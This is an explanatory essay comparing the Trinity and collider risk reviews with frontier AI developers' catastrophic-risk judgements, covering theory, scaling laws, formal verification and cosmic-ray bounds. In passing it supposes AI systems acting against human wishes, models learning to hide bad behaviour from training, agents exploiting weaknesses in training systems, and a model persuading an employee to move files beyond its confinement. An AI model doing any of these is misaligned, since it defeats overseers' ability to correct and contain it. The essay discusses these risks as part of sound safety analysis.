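# What the Trinity and collider risk assessments imply for AI developers judging catastrophic risk

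## The three physics safety reviews and the decision AI developers face

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, and before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, physicists examined whether their own experiment could destroy the world. Each time they concluded it would not and went ahead. The colliders were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar judgement. Some of the people who build these models warn that the technology could cause human extinction, and the companies have to decide whether the next step is safe enough to take.

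The comparison with AI predates the current AI boom. In 2009 Eric Johnson, a lawyer at the University of North Dakota, argued in a law review that courts should be ready to halt an experiment that might end the world, and thought the same approach would suit artificial intelligence. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reported his proposal and some sharp replies from physicists. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* includes Trinity, RHIC and AI among its five cases. People cite the physics episodes for different purposes. Some treat them as a standard of care that AI companies fail to meet, and some treat them, especially Trinity, as a warning about races. Others take them as proof that doomsday fears don't come true.

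### Los Alamos, 1942 to 1945

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere predates the Los Alamos laboratory. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how such a bomb might behave. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already considering a second kind of weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb (one that splits heavy nuclei) would start fusion (the joining of light ones) in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked what a bomb that could do this would do to the nitrogen in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they react, and if that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei react, the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere.

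Oppenheimer took the idea by train to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men met at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake and agreed that the question needed further experiments. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he put it in a 1991 interview that Horgan later printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the question to Konopinski, who compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would radiate away, and reached the same conclusion. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s, when physicists did so with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge. The paper that people now cite, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin,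 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, and stayed secret until the 1970s. According to a journalist's 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of the reaction had been above about three in a million.

The test, which Oppenheimer named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The device used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and the laboratory's leaders did not trust such an intricate design without a full-scale trial. By then people on the site mostly worried more about the bomb failing than about it igniting the atmosphere. According to Carr (2021), *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on a yield of zero, and Oppenheimer stood to lose ten dollars if the bomb worked. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets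 on whether a successful test would destroy the world. The explosion released the energy of about 25,000 tons of TNT, by Los Alamos's latest estimate, and did not ignite the atmosphere.

### Brookhaven, 1999

The next episode began with concern from the public rather than from physicists. Brookhaven had built RHIC to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, briefly recreating the loose quarks and gluons that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. (Quarks make up protons and neutrons, and gluons hold the quarks together.) In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed an exchange between Walter Wagner, a reader who feared that the collisions might be catastrophic, and the theorist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek discussed a disaster involving "strangelets", particles of a hypothetical kind of matter, but dismissed it as not plausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016)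 recounts that his comments nevertheless brought a surge of inquiries from the press.

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the disaster scenarios. They finished by the end of September. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three possible catastrophes, found that well-established physics ruled out all of them, and saw no reason to delay the machine. They gave their numerical results as the probability of a single dangerous event over RHIC's planned ten years of operation, about 200 billion gold collisions, but declined to say how small that probability would have to be to be acceptable. Wagner sued in California and New York, and the courts dismissed both suits on procedural grounds. RHIC began colliding nuclei in the summer of 2000 and ran for a quarter of a century, well past its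 planned life. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) announced the last collisions on 6 February 2026.

### CERN, 2003 and 2008

CERN's management expected the same questions about the LHC. The Brookhaven committee had ruled out black holes, arguing that gravity is far too weak at the scale of a particle collision. Since then, in 2002, the string theorist Steven Giddings had suggested that the LHC might make microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN's director-general set up a panel of six physicists, five of them from other institutions. Their fourteen-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), accepted that black holes might appear but held that they would evaporate before doing any damage.

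Some physicists continued to speculate that the black holes might not evaporate, so in 2007 CERN appointed a second panel, this time with only one outsider among its five members. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) rechecked the 2003 arguments using newer theory and eight years of data from RHIC, and confirmed them. CERN released the review in June 2008, when it still hoped to have protons in the machine by August, according to Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008). The president of CERN's Council wanted a separate opinion. Five physicists from the CERN Scientific Policy Committee examined the review, and the full committee, whose members come from outside CERN, endorsed the result, according to its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. Opponents filed lawsuits in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and the European Court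 of Human Rights, but by early 2010 no court had ruled on the merits, Cartlidge noted.

The first beam went round the LHC on 10 September 2008, the date most accounts of the scare give, but it produced no collisions. A few days later an accident damaged 53 magnets, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider starts up*. CERN's *LHC Commissioning 2009* logs the first collisions, the events people had feared, on 23 November 2009, more than a year later. The machine then ran, with breaks for upgrades, until its last beams on 27 June 2026 (CERN Courier, *The LHC completes its third run*, 2026). CERN is now rebuilding parts of it and plans to start a more intense version in 2030.

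### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a tiny lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, in nearly equal numbers. According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, most theoretical work predicts that such lumps would fall apart within a billionth of a second. The fear was that one would last long enough to start converting the ordinary matter it touched, and that this would continue until the Earth was a small, extremely dense ball. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this could happen only if four conditions were all met. Strange matter would have to be stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star, even very small lumps of it would have to survive for a while, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The lump would also need a negative electric charge, because nuclei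 are positive and would repel a positive lump. The concern applies mainly to collisions between heavy nuclei, which RHIC was built to produce and the LHC produces only some of the time.

A microscopic black hole would form if a collision packed enough energy into a small enough space for gravity to trap it. Two protons colliding in the LHC carry only about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding in flight, which is far too little in Einstein's theory of gravity. In some theories with extra dimensions, gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, and a black hole becomes conceivable. Physicists would still expect it to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, a quantum process by which black holes lose energy, although no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect that process directly when Ellis and colleagues wrote. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to be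 stable, contrary to expectation, move slowly enough to stay inside the Earth, and swallow matter fast enough to be a threat.

Vacuum decay is the strangest of the three hazards. Physicists think of empty space as having a structure that could in principle exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. That region would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including other stars and galaxies, whereas a strangelet or a black hole would destroy only the Earth. To assess this risk, both laboratories relied heavily on evidence from cosmic rays, natural particles that have been colliding throughout the universe for billions of years at higher energies than the machines reach.

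### What an AI developer decides

An AI model has no single switch-on. Its developer takes a series of decisions and could in principle stop at any of them.

The series starts with training. The developer feeds text and other data through a large neural network for weeks or months, on many thousands of chips, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. More training on particular tasks then shapes how it behaves. Engineers learn much of what the model can do by testing it during and after training, because they do not program its abilities one by one. The developer next decides whether its own staff may use the model, often as an agent that writes and runs code on company systems with little supervision. Internal use can begin well before the public hears of the model.

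Release is the step outsiders see. A developer can offer the model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. The remaining decision is whether to let the model help build its successor, by writing training code, producing training data or running experiments. In practice this overlaps with internal use, but it raises the further worry that a flaw in one model might pass into the next and that the work might move faster than people can check it.

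Developers consider two kinds of catastrophe at these points. Misuse means that a person uses the model to do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or launching cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some stage in a 1951 passage that AI Impacts quotes. Large-scale misuse becomes possible once a model is public or someone steals its weights, while loss of control could begin earlier, inside the company.

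### The documents behind the decision

Four kinds of document now go with these decisions, though companies use the names loosely and not every company produces all four.

A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy, written before any particular model exists. It lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company will put in place if a model has them. For example, it might require that a model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon have filters that block such requests and tighter security around its weights. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised theirs. The frameworks cover misuse in most detail and deal with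 loss of control mainly through thresholds for how far a model can act alone or speed up AI research.

A company releases a *system card* with a particular model. It describes the evaluations (structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do), their results, and the safeguards the company has added. A system card can run to hundreds of pages without an overall judgement of how much danger remains. The company makes that judgement in a *risk report*, where it states how large it thinks the remaining risk is, given the test results, its safeguards and its experience of earlier models. A risk report can cover models that only the company's own staff use.

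A *safety case*, which is narrower and stricter, is a written argument that one system is safe enough for one stated use. The author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which part would have to be wrong for the main claim to fail. The form comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators have to satisfy a regulator. Cartlidge uses the term for CERN's 2008 review, and it fits reasonably well because that review concerned one machine and its planned collisions.

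In outline, this is what people had to go on in the physics cases, and what AI developers have:

| Kind of evidence | Trinity | RHIC and LHC | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Calculation of energy gained and lost in hot air | Established physics, plus speculation about extra dimensions and strange matter | No agreed way to calculate the risk |
| Natural evidence | None in the 1946 paper | Cosmic rays striking the Earth, Moon and stars | No close natural counterpart |
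| Tests beforehand | No earlier nuclear explosion | Earlier accelerators, including RHIC for the LHC | Evaluations of each model |
| Operating record | None before the test | None at first; now 2000–2026 and 2009–2026 | Years of use of earlier models |
| Stated probability | Compton's reported three in a million, which Bethe rejected | Upper limits for some of the dangers | Personal estimates, from about 1% to near certainty |
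| Written argument | Secret wartime work; main paper in 1946 | Public reports in 1999, 2003 and 2008 | System cards, risk reports, some safety cases |
| Reviewers | The project's own physicists | Panels that the laboratories appointed | Mostly company staff, with some outside testers |

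## Calculating the danger from theory

Scientists at Los Alamos based their safety judgement almost entirely on theory. The fullest publicly available version of their calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the 1946 paper by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. Fusion could spread through the atmosphere only if hot air gained energy from it faster than it radiated energy away.

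### Energy gained and lost in hot air

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* first identifies the most dangerous reaction. Air is nearly all nitrogen and oxygen, and oxygen nuclei are so stable that they have little energy to release. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways. One makes a single silicon nucleus, but it happens rarely and releases its energy as a gamma ray, which would not help keep the surrounding air hot. The paper chooses the reaction that makes a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and assumes that every fusion takes this path. Because momentum is conserved, the lighter helium nucleus carries most of the energy, about 15 MeV.

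They also considered the hydrogen in clouds of steam that a bomb might raise from the sea, and the chance that fragments from one reaction would set off others. Neither added much to the danger they calculated.

Next they needed the rate of the reaction, which nobody had measured. Physicists express the chance that two nuclei react as a cross section, the size of the target that one presents to the other. The authors used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as though every collision that brought two nuclei into contact made them fuse. In one version of the calculation they kept this value at all energies. In the other they let it fall at energies below about 8.6 MeV, where the electric repulsion between the nuclei keeps them apart unless they get through by quantum tunnelling. The energy gained per nucleus each second is then

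½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section times the relative speed, averaged over all the speeds in a hot gas. (The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.) With the constant cross section, this comes to about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees.

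Air that hot loses energy through its electrons. The nuclei share energy quickly with one another and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to X-rays. The paper calculates the rate of loss by assuming a temperature for the nuclei and finding the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it.

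They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It is huge at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, and on the worst assumptions it falls to a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV. That is a thin margin when the danger is the end of the world, and they found it disquieting.

The margin matters only if a bomb can heat enough air to such a temperature. In a small patch, the helium nuclei would fly out into cold air before passing on their energy. The authors estimated that the nuclei would travel about 57 metres, so a sphere of at least that radius would have to be hot throughout. It would contain about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating them all to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of bomb material. The authors reckoned that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, so the bomb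 would have to fission at least a hundred times as much. The Trinity device fissioned about a kilogram, roughly a hundred million times too little.

A reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into carbon and oxygen would need a much smaller hot sphere, about seven metres in radius, because those heavier fragments stop sooner. But it releases less energy, which makes the safety factor larger.

The paper then assumes a bomb big enough to start the burning, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In such a large region of hot air, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more of the electrons' energy (the inverse Compton effect). This cooling would quench the burning within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

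The paper ends less confidently than it begins. Its authors conceded a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They added that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactivity. They called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

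### What the physicists knew before the test

The paper came after the test, but popular accounts sometimes reverse the order. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) dates it to about six months before the test. The mistake makes the episode look more orderly than it was, because it implies that a safety report was finished before the test.

It is harder to establish what the physicists did have. Bethe made his estimate in 1942, and in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he recalled finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it remains unpublished. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, gives the best account of the early work. It was written in 1946 and 1947 but stayed out of circulation until 1961. According to the history,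 the physicists assumed early in the project that only the most energetic reaction would occur and that its cross section was as large as theory allowed. Even under these assumptions, at a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about a hundred times what they thought necessary to ignite deuterium, and even further above what a fission bomb would reach.

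The 1946 argument seems to have existed in outline before the test, with the same worst-case assumptions. But the history was written after the bomb had worked, when Hawkins and colleagues had no reason to dwell on doubts. They concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Teller, however, told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to emphasize the old uncertainty. Bethe and Compton later remembered the wartime assessment very differently.

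Experimenters at Oak Ridge made the missing measurements in the 1950s and, according to Wiescher and Langanke, were not told directly why anyone wanted them. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 paper had assumed. Nuclear explosions also heat the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature the nuclei rarely come close enough to fuse.

### Assumptions that err in a known direction

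In engineering, an assumption is conservative if any error in it makes the danger look bigger than it is. The ignition paper relies on such assumptions. The exact energy gain from fusion and loss to radiation were unknown, so the paper uses a value for the gain that was almost certainly too high and a value for the loss that was, if anything, too low. If the low value for the loss still exceeds the high value for the gain, then the true loss exceeds the true gain, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require knowing the cross section. The paper also leaves out effects that would have helped the case for safety but were not fully understood.

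The method needs much background knowledge. Teller had named one way the disaster could happen, so the physicists knew which quantities mattered. They also knew which way each quantity pushed the result, since the reaction could only gain more energy if nitrogen were more reactive. The worst case also had a limit, because the difference in mass between the starting nuclei and the products fixes the energy of a fusion, however the bomb is arranged.

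Conservation of energy supports an even simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the reaction rate. Hot space fills with radiation, which absorbs an enormous amount of heat. Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, made this argument in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), after a magazine article revived the fear of ignition. He explained that even if all the nitrogen in a region of air burned, the region would settle at less than 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million degrees, with over 99% of the energy in radiation. That is thousands of times cooler than the temperatures at which the 1946 safety factor becomes small.

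Livermore also reran the problem on its computers with assumptions that nobody believed. Its physicists made the nitrogen cross section five times the geometric size at high energies, and kept it at one barn down to energies where fusion practically never happens. They multiplied the measured rates of other reactions by ten to a thousand. They then simulated a bomb of 375 megatons, some 15,000 times as powerful as Trinity. The reactions added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before stopping, because the air near the bomb lost heat too fast. Multiplying the cross section by five would more than cancel the 1946 paper's safety factor of 1.6, so this result doesn't depend on that thin margin.

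Batzel described a model of a 500-megaton explosion in an ocean with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium. The burning deuterium added 0.006% to the explosion's energy. Two Livermore physicists later found that for an ocean to burn, it would need twenty times as much deuterium as the real one and an explosion of 20 million megatons.

Pessimistic assumptions protect against errors in the quantities an analysis includes, but not against a reaction that nobody thought to include. In 1954, Los Alamos's Castle Bravo bomb was far more powerful than predicted because the calculations had neglected a lithium reaction. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) concedes this limit when it mentions some less simple mode of burning. Air has only a few ingredients, though, so it was at least possible to consider them one by one.

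### Scaling laws and what they leave out

AI has one body of theory that makes accurate numerical predictions. Before a large training run, developers can forecast the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it. The curves are called scaling laws. The best-known one, which DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 models in 2022, has the form

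loss = 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where P is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The first term is the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. Ten times as many weights cuts the second term by a bit more than half. Other researchers have since disputed the constants, but the general shape has held up well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

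The scaling law's prediction is impressive and resembles physics, but it predicts loss, which is an average over an enormous amount of text, most of it harmless. The dangerous behaviour a developer worries about may be very rare. A model that would help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of a million could have practically the same loss as a model that never would. The scaling law also doesn't cover the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

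Extending a trend can give the wrong forecast even for ordinary abilities. OpenAI's 2023 report included a test of whether models could judge if a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well. Forecasters who rely on such trends could miss a similar improvement in a more dangerous ability.

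A scaling law is also a fit to past results. It doesn't describe how a model would cause a catastrophe, so it contains nothing that corresponds to the energy gain and loss in hot air. That makes it hard to say which assumptions would be conservative. Assuming that a model is more capable than the tests suggest is probably pessimistic for misuse, since a more capable model could give a criminal more help. But a more capable model may also understand its instructions better and make fewer blunders. Similarly, more training against bad behaviour can remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. Whether an assumption overstates or understates the risk depends on which danger is being considered, and sometimes nobody knows.

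A developer can still assume the worst about a model's motives, and this is a sensible precaution. But the developer has no equivalent of the 17.7 MeV from which to calculate how much harm a hostile model could do. Nobody can examine a model's weights and derive an upper limit on the plans it could devise or the people it could persuade to help.

### Proofs about software

Mathematics can supply a different kind of limit. In formal verification, an engineer writes down precisely what a program must or must not do (the specification) and then proves, in a form a computer can check, that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only the inputs somebody tested. Formal verification was rare because experts needed years to verify even a small operating system.

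AI has now made formal software verification much less laborious. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs rely on. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs concern the compiled code, the version a machine runs, which matters because a compiler can introduce mistakes.

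EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 small test programs, which engineers normally use to feed random data to a library, would each finish without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs cover any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They do not show that the 123 libraries are secure, since a library could pass and still give wrong answers or leak a secret without a memory error. Within those limits, the result is the kind the Los Alamos physicists sought, because it covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

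Nobody has a proof of this kind for the behavior of the model that wrote the proofs. One reason is that a frontier model has a vast number of weights. The greater obstacle is that "this model never helps anyone do serious harm" is harder to express in logic than "this program never writes outside its own memory," because the same paragraph of chemistry may teach one reader and help another do harm. Researchers can also explain only part of what the weights do, because no engineer gave each weight a purpose.

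### The proposal for provably safe AI

Some researchers think developers should stop accepting this and build systems that do allow proof. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest case for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that however clever artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking, becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They compared the limits set by proof to those a conservation law sets on a physical machine, saying that properly designed hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine.

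Their plan starts from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical even when finding it is extremely hard, so people would not need to trust whatever produced it. A possibly hostile AI could write both the program and the proof, and a simple checker would reject any invalid proof.

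Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to machines that act in the world. In their example, terrorists want AI to help them make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce any molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips in the data centre would not run uncertified programs. The DNA synthesiser would require its own proof before making anything, and the drones meant to spray the virus would also require one before operating. An attacker would have to get past all of these barriers.

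They accepted that today's neural networks would not fit the scheme, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They proposed using networks to discover useful knowledge and then rewriting it as ordinary code, so that the system people finally used would mostly not be a neural network. An AI might write the code directly, or researchers might extract it by examining the network's inner workings to find out what it has learned.

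One of their predictions has come true sooner than many people expected. In 2023 they cited a program that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection, and they admitted that AI did not yet have all the abilities the plan required. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of code. AI's lack of skill at writing proofs is no longer a strong objection to the proposal.

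The remaining objections concern what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to write the specifications, with help from AI, and suggested starting with easy ones, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as too complex for now, although that is the requirement the whole argument is about. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates requirements from plain language into logic, the result is usually well formed but often doesn't mean what the person intended. If a flawless proof of the wrong requirement makes people less careful, it is worse than having no proof.

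The survey also describes a study in which a checker reviewed agents' actions one at a time as they carried out transactions for customers. The checker intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. This is a problem for a plan that puts a checkpoint in front of every chip and machine, although Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that their checkpoints would be far stricter.

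A proof about the physical world also needs a mathematical model of that world. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that formal guarantees hold within the model and apply to reality only as far as the model describes it well. This is a small worry for a processor, because engineers designed it and know how it should behave, but a large one for a virus. A DNA synthesiser that required proof of safety would need a theory that predicts from a genetic sequence what the resulting organism does to a human body, and biologists have no such theory. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), added that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised.

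The Los Alamos calculation had this problem too, since it also relied on a model. The problem was less serious there because the relevant physics was well understood and the model needed only a few ingredients, whereas a model of everything an AI might affect would have to include people.

Supporters have been working on this. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model of their surroundings while building a simplified symbolic version that a computer can reason about. The agent would keep measuring how far the simplified version departs from what it observes, and correct it. If developers could measure and bound that error, they would have something like the physicists' pessimistic cross section, a figure for how wrong the model might be. The paper offers this as a vision, and its evidence for feasibility comes from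 separate pieces of the method, which is some way from a working guarantee for a frontier model.

Rewriting a network's knowledge as code also has a drawback. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among promising research programmes but illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist who can usually write down a method for steering a rocket as a program, but cannot write down how they recognise their mother. If much of what makes a language model useful resembles the second skill, the provable version will be much less useful than the original, and a company under commercial pressure may not want it.

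*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises an objection from mathematical logic. It argues that any sound system of verification has a limited capacity for description, and that some cases contain more information than it can handle. More computing power would not help. This seems a weaker objection to the 2023 proposal than it sounds, because it means that some safe systems will never have a proof of safety. Engineers could build only the systems that do have one, and the proposal would forbid the rest anyway. The objection would be stronger if no AI powerful enough to be worth building could be proved safe, but nobody has shown that.

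Developers judging a model today can make the most practical use of proof by applying it to the computer systems around the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda and recommends it for the systems on which companies train and run their models, partly because AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in them. It acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk. For instance, a company could prove that a program confined to one part of a computer cannot read the files in another. If the hardware behaved as specified, this would limit the model however clever it was. But an employee with valid credentials could still copy the files across if the model gave them a convincing reason.

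## Bounding the danger by what nature has already done

The collider physicists had a long natural record of similar events, which Los Alamos lacked. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and many carry more energy than the LHC can give a particle. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, some should have done so by now. In the *cosmic-ray argument*, physicists infer from the survival of these bodies that a collision in the machine is very unlikely to be dangerous. They can also put a number on that probability without knowing how a disaster would unfold.

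The argument works only if the natural collisions are at least as dangerous as those in the machine and a past disaster would have left a trace that people could see today. Most disputes about the argument concern one of these two conditions.

### From a clean record to a maximum chance

Suppose that each collision has the same small chance p of causing a disaster, and that N collisions have passed without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. If p were any larger, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so with 95% confidence

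p < 3/N

This is the zero-event bound. For example, three hundred safe trials rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Showing that something is a thousand times safer takes a thousand times as many trials.

Ellis and colleagues supplied the numbers for the LHC. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. It needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on collision between two LHC protons. Cosmic rays above that energy are rare, and a given square centimetre of the Earth's surface receives one about every 600,000 years. But the Earth has a lot of square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck it. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. (CERN's summary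 for the public puts it at about a million.)

Applying the zero-event bound to these figures puts the chance of catastrophe below 10⁻²² per collision, or about three in 100,000 for the LHC's whole programme. That limit is ten times the chance at which Compton reportedly would have stopped the bomb project. The limit is this high because the Earth is a small target. The Sun has 10,000 times the surface area and has survived the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes, which lowers the limit to three in a billion. Counting all the stars in the visible universe gives about 10³¹ programmes and a limit of 3 × 10⁻³¹.

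These figures are upper limits, though they are easily mistaken for estimates. Kent (2003) stressed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the record is just as consistent with zero risk, which current theory implies. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit.

### The limits for RHIC

The Brookhaven committee had an easy time with vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so they put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. RHIC used gold, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Since a collision needs two of them,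 the count falls by a factor of ten billion and the limit rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still absurdly small. (They set their limits at the chance that would have produced about one disaster in the natural record. At 95% confidence each would be three times as high.)

Strangelets were harder. The committee looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has plenty of iron in its surface, so heavy nuclei from space hit heavy nuclei in the rock. A strangelet made this way would usually plough into the rock at high speed and break up before it could do any harm. To allow for this, they counted only one collision in a million. The limit then depended on which collisions they treated as comparable to RHIC's:

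| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

Natural collisions that more closely resemble RHIC's are rarer, and the closest match provides no limit. Jaffe and colleagues gave the most weight to the figure for iron at the lower energy, because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for producing them. That seems reasonable, but it means they relied on theory to decide which observations counted.

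In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), a group at CERN, tried to do without such help. They first noted that conventional reasoning from the Moon's survival limited the risk only to about one in a thousand for five years of running. They then considered a worse case, in which a strangelet might form almost at rest in the laboratory because RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy. On the Moon, strangelets formed this way would fly off at nearly the speed of light, and practically none would survive. If strangelets formed only in this way, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC was safe.

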